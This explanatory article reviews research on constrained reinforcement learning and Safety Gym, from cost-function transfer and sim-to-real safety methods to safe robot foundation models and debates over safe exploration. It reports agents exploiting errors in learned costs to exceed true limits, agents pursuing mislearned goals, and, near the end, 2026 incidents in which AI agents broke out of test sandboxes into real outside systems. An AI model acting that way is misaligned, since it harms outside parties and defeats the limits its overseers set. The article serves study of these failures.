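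Chirra and colleagues tested transfer between robots by learning a cost function with Point and using it to train Doggo on the same task. On Goal, Doggo's return was 1.20 with the transferred cost and 1.45 with the true one, and its average cost stayed under the limit of 40. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) demonstrates constraint transfer in two robot settings, carrying a tray and following a wall. These results are encouraging, but they fall far short of showing that a robot could learn a rule against hitting people in one job and obey it in a very different one.

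A learned constraint can also fail to transfer from one machine to another. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, give the example of a driver avoiding trees. A good driver avoids both the trees and every position and speed from which a crash has become inevitable, so an algorithm that learns from the driver's demonstrations cannot separate the two and will forbid both. In simulations, the forbidden region was larger for a car that turned and changed speed less easily. A more agile car given that constraint would avoid places where it could drive safely. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from several machines and forbidding only what all of them forbid.

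### What remains hard

Demonstrations have a more basic limitation. Yue and colleagues show that an algorithm can infer that an action is forbidden only if the action would have earned more reward than the expert's behavior. If an expert never breaks a vase but would have gained nothing by breaking it, the demonstrations contain no evidence of a prohibition. If a later task puts the vase in the robot's way, the learned cost function would not penalize breaking it.

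One response is to forbid everything the expert didn't do, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that this can cause very poor performance on new tasks. A better one is to collect demonstrations of several tasks, since an action that is useless in one task may be useful in another. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) reports that this approach identified constraints that would be difficult to learn from a single task.

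An agent can also exploit errors in a learned cost. Chua and colleagues argue that constraints discourage agents from gaining reward in unintended ways, because training penalises violations. That works only for violations the cost function captures. If it underestimates the danger of some states, an agent that maximises reward has an incentive to enter them. On Li and colleagues' three navigation tasks, agents trained with the standard preference model satisfied the learned constraint but exceeded the true limit by about 20% to 35%. On the three tasks with a speed limit, the excess was at most 18%, and one task had none.

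New feedback during training can correct some of these errors. When Li and colleagues trained PbCRL's cost model only on data collected in advance, the agent's true cost on the Goal task was 22.7, above the limit of 20. The cost fell to 18.5 when they also labelled some of the agent's new behaviour as it learned.

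## Whether simple simulated robots tell us about real machines and advanced AI

Nearly all the robot experiments described so far took place in simulators, so critics doubt that the results apply to physical machines, or to AI systems far more capable than Point, Car and Doggo. Recent hardware experiments partly settle the question for physical machines, but the debate about advanced AI still rests more on argument than on evidence.

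### What the simulation leaves out

Ray and colleagues wrote that practical safety problems in robotics inspired their arenas, but the arenas were "not exact simulations" of those problems. Safety Gym's hazards, for instance, have no physical substance, so driving over one only raises the robot's cost count. A real wet floor or stairwell would also change what the robot could do next. The software resets everything at the end of each episode, so no mistake has lasting effects.

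Sensing is easier too. A real lidar measures distances with beams of light, and other software has to work out what the beams hit. Safety Gym's default "pseudo-lidar" calculates its readings from the positions of the objects in the arena, with separate readings for each kind of object, so the robot never has to tell a vase from a goal marker. Walking is also easier than in reality, because OpenAI designed Doggo so that random movements would keep it upright and carry it some distance.

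Although the layouts change, the agent is trained and tested on arenas from the same distribution. Its score therefore shows how well it copes with new arrangements of familiar objects, but not what would happen if the floor were slippery or a sensor failed. The tasks also omit non-physical harms, though the 2019 paper gave the example of recommender systems that show people extremist content.

These simplifications weaken the evidence from successes more than the evidence from failures. An algorithm that cannot avoid hazards when the software reports where they all are is unlikely to do better when it has to find them itself. Doggo's poor results under constraints are therefore informative, even though the robot is unrealistic. A good score is much weaker evidence, because the algorithm may depend on help that a physical robot wouldn't have.

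### Cameras and a real box

CRAX shows how much an algorithm's performance depends on sensing. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO and three constrained algorithms on 64×64-pixel colour images instead of the usual sensor readings. On five of the eight tasks, no algorithm learned a meaningful policy, not even PPO. On the other three, the easiest levels of Goal, Push and Circle with the Point robot, every algorithm earned less reward with a camera on the robot than with sensor readings, and less still with a camera outside it. No algorithm learned to push the block using the outside camera. Training on images also made it harder to stay under the cost limit.

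PPO failed as well, so the main obstacle on those five tasks was learning to see and act at all, not the constraint. Starting with a vision system that already works may help. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) gave their algorithm an image encoder they had already trained. The algorithm learned to swing a pendulum upright from greyscale images of the same size, earning near-optimal reward while staying within its cost limit. That task is much simpler than crossing a cluttered arena.

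The most direct test of Safety Gym on a physical machine avoided the problem of vision. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, built a tabletop version of the Push task, in which a robot arm's fingertip had to push a box to a goal around hazards and a pillar. They adjusted the object sizes and robot shape in a simulator to match the real set-up, trained two policies there, and ran both on the arm without further training.

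One policy used TRPO-Lagrangian. The other used the paper's own method, in which RL only chooses where the robot should go next, a conventional planner finds a path that avoids the obstacles, and a third component follows that path. Neither policy incurred any cost over ten layouts. The planner-based policy succeeded in eight of them and TRPO-Lagrangian in none. As in simulation, TRPO-Lagrangian moved the arm towards the box but could not push the box to the goal.

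This experiment shows that a Safety Gym policy can work on a real machine, and that the benchmark predicted which method would fail. But Yang and colleagues converted the objects' positions into pseudo-lidar readings, so the machine used the benchmark's simplified sensing, and their obstacles stood still. Position errors had mattered even in the simulator. When they gave the planner the obstacles' exact positions in one Push task, its average reward rose from 4.3 to 10.0.

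### Why a limit met in simulation can fail

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy behaves in a simulator and how it behaves on a physical machine. Engineers commonly address it with domain randomisation, which means training the policy in many versions of the simulator that vary in friction, weight and other properties. A policy can then meet a safety limit on average while exceeding it in some versions. Suppose a policy incurs a safety cost per episode of 5 on a rough floor, 15 on an ordinary one and 40 on a slippery one. Its average of 20 is under a limit of 25, but if the real floor is slippery, the robot will incur 40.

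As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, prove that the cost on the real machine is at most the average cost in simulation plus an allowance for the mismatch between the two. Nobody can calculate the allowance without data from the machine, so they estimate it. At each step, several versions of the simulator predict what will happen next, and the algorithm trains on the cost

c + κv

where c is the ordinary cost, v measures how much the predictions disagree, and κ is a positive weight. The policy then avoids situations that the simulators cannot agree about. For a four-legged robot, disagreement rose sharply at moments when it stumbled or flipped over. As and colleagues report that policies trained this way met their cost limits on two physical robots without any practice on them.

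Any algorithm for a CMDP can use the adjusted cost, so this is a good reply to the claim that constrained RL only works in simulators. But the method still depends on the simulator. If every version of the simulator leaves out the same effect, such as a delay in the motors, their predictions will match and all be wrong. The safety proof assumes that the mismatch stays within bounds.

### Learning on the machine itself

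A policy that arrives fully trained does no exploring on the machine, so these transfers don't test safe exploration as Ray and colleagues meant it. Wendl and colleagues did test it, on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Their algorithm, SOOPER, needs a cautious policy that is already safe, which in this case came from a simulator. At every step it does the following:

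1. The new policy proposes an action.
2. The algorithm adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the car took that action and then followed the cautious policy.
3. If the total is below the limit, the car takes the action. Otherwise the cautious policy chooses instead.

The algorithm learns a model of the world from the car's real runs, and the new policy improves by practising in that model. A practice run ends as soon as the cautious policy would have stepped in, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from there. The agent therefore learns to keep control wherever it can safely do better than the cautious policy.

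Over five repeats on the real car, the new policy eventually earned about twice as much reward as the cautious one, and average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. This is the best evidence so far that constrained RL can do what its proponents wanted in 2019. It also supports their recommendation to use predictive models, because the car did not have to learn about danger mainly by hitting tyres.

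The proof that SOOPER stays safe assumes that the cautious policy it starts from is safe and that the model's uncertainty estimates are correct. For a new task near people, obtaining such a policy may take most of the effort. The guarantee also limits expected cost, so the objection to averages still applies.

Other researchers working with physical robots add protection outside the training objective. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) describes a filter that corrects a trained policy's commands as the robot moves. The filter substantially reduced violations on a robot arm and a humanoid, with no measurable loss of normal performance. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that CMDPs and shields can protect hardware during learning, but objects that they often need complicated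 equipment. Its method uses simple geometric rules instead.

### Large robot models

Researchers have also applied constrained RL to much larger systems. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a Lagrangian method to train such models in simulated homes, drawing on 150,000 indoor scenes. The constraints covered getting stuck in corners, hitting things the robot had seen earlier but could no longer see, damaging fragile objects nearby, knocking down precariously placed ones, and touching dangerous equipment.

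They compared their model with FLaRe, which trains a vision-language-action model for task success alone, and with a version of FLaRe that subtracts a fixed penalty for cost from the reward. Each cell gives the success rate and the average cost per episode.

| Task | SafeVLA | FLaRe | FLaRe with fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 86.5% / 1.9 | 82.2% / 12.4 | 75.0% / 4.8 |
| Pick up an object | 92.8% / 0.4 | 91.2% / 7.1 | 91.8% / 7.5 |
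| Find and pick up | 63.7% / 8.1 | 60.5% / 43.4 | 45.0% / 18.2 |

Across the three tasks, SafeVLA's cost was 84% lower than FLaRe's, and it succeeded slightly more often. Its highest cost in any episode was about a thirty-fifth of FLaRe's. So the method that lost nearly all its reward with Doggo in 2019 can work well on a model that can already do its task. However, Zhang and colleagues set the cost limit at 20% of FLaRe's cost, so the limit was a target for improvement rather than a level of harm that anyone had judged acceptable.

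One of their tests bears on the complaint that simple simulations teach too little. They repeated the training in plain one-room scenes without the dangerous features. On the object-finding task, average cost rose from 1.9 to 5.0, which was worse than with the fixed penalty, and success fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. The algorithm was the same, so the difference came from the scenes. Giving objects unfamiliar colours also raised the cost of finding one, to 3.1, though this was still far below FLaRe's cost in familiar conditions.

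There is less evidence from a physical robot. Zhang and colleagues ran a policy for the picking-up task on a two-armed machine and report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they give no success rate or cost. They also used separate software to turn camera images into estimates of each object's position and orientation, so the test provides little evidence about whether safe behaviour learned from simulated images transfers to real ones.

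Later researchers have mostly attacked SafeVLA's use of average cost. *VLSA* (2025) objects that it needs expensive retraining and makes safety a soft objective, and proposes a layer that enforces constraints while the robot acts. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, keep the training but change what it measures. They use a function ℓ that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and estimate

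V(s) = max over π of min over t ≥ 0 of γᵗ ℓ(sₜ)

where s is the current state and γ again gives less weight to later steps. An average adds up every step, while this value depends on the worst one. It is negative if no policy can avoid a violation, as when a car is approaching a wall too fast to brake. In states where the estimate is comfortably positive, the model trains only for reward. Elsewhere, it trains only to become safer.

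Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, ShieldVLA's cost was on average 57% lower than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher. But ShieldVLA still uses average cost per episode to set the strength of its safety training, much as a Lagrangian method does. Tayal and Nambi also do not formally claim that the trained model is safe, because it learns V from limited data and from another AI model's ratings of camera images.

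*SafeDojo* (2026) addresses harm during training, which it says model-free constrained methods handle badly. Its robot model practises inside a video model that predicts the results of actions, including collisions. This moves exploration back into a simulator, though one learned from data.

### What counts as an accident

Safety Gym's relevance to advanced AI depends partly on what "safe exploration" means. After its release, alignment researchers debated the usual definition, which is that an agent should explore without making accidental mistakes.

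To an engineer, an accident is any harm the system does that the engineer did not intend. But a very capable system might have goals of its own, and an accident could then mean an outcome that the system did not intend. Making fewer mistakes of this kind would not make a system with harmful goals any safer, and critics of the definition argued that avoiding them is a matter of capability, not safety.

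Defenders answered that machine-learning researchers already use the engineer's definition, and Safety Gym's cost rate depends on it. The definition makes sense for a self-driving car, because engineers know what a collision is and can use that knowledge to guide training. The defenders agreed that it suits powerful AI less well, since it depends on the judgement of someone outside the system.

The critics also regarded constraints as another way of writing part of the objective, so that constrained RL mostly concerns specifying what people want. They thought the distinctive problem of safe exploration lay in the difference between exploring within an episode and exploring across episodes. Within an episode, an agent may look for information that it can use before the episode ends, such as the way out of a maze, and ordinary reward encourages this. Exploring across episodes means trying something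 that may go badly now so that later policies improve. Ordinary reward doesn't encourage this, so designers add it, for instance by making some actions random. On this account, the useful work is to make such experiments less harmful, and Safety Gym contributes by counting cost over the whole of training.

The critics also wanted research on agents that learn the wrong goal. Suppose an agent trains in small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then enters a larger maze where the arrow is somewhere else. If it has learned to look for arrows, it will explore to find the arrow. It has no reason to try both the arrow and the exit to discover which one its designers wanted, so exploration would make it better at pursuing the wrong goal. Safety Gym cannot detect this problem because it trains and tests agents on the same goals.

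A researcher who had worked on Safety Gym expected the distinction between the two kinds of exploring to fade, since people learn without dividing their lives into episodes. The researcher expected the distinction between accidents and lesser harms to fade too. A robot arm, for example, should avoid both crashing into a table and making movements that wear it out. People in the field joke that current methods learn not to run into a wall by running into it millions of times. On the researcher's view, the central aim is to learn about harm from as little of it as possible.

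This makes Safety Gym modestly relevant to advanced AI, since any system that learns by acting will benefit from needing fewer bad experiences. SOOPER's race car shows that progress is possible, but it still trained in episodes, with a reset after each one, and Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an open problem. Efficiency also doesn't correct an agent that has learned to seek the arrow, since the agent would only find the arrow sooner.

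### The forecast and the events of 2026

Ray and colleagues argued that safe exploration was urgent because they expected training to move into the real world. For robots, this has only partly happened. The race car learned on hardware, but SafeVLA and SPiDR trained in simulators. Simulators have also become much faster, and CRAX can run about a million steps per second on some tasks.

Language-model agents have come closer to the forecast because they learn by operating actual software, though inside sandboxes. These are isolated computing environments meant to contain mistakes, like the barrier around OpenAI's flailing robot arm. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes such a system for training an agent called ROME. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes another, which has supported the RL training and evaluation of DeepSeek's models since V3.2. The paper also discusses agent behaviour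 that compromises tasks or disrupts the computing environment, and the system uses access controls to reduce the risk.

Such barriers can fail. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported on the OpenAI case in August, and Anthropic reported on its own cases in September. These incidents happened during evaluations, not training, so they don't confirm the forecast, but they support the broader concern behind it that an agent working by trial and error can do harm outside the experiment.

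They don't show that a cost limit would have prevented the harm. In a cybersecurity test, breaking into a computer is the task, so the same action can be acceptable on one machine and harmful on another. A cost function would have had to distinguish the two cases during training, and the agent would have had to recognise the difference later, in a situation its training may not have covered. If the limit on average cost had been above 0, an agent could have met it and still broken into some real systems.
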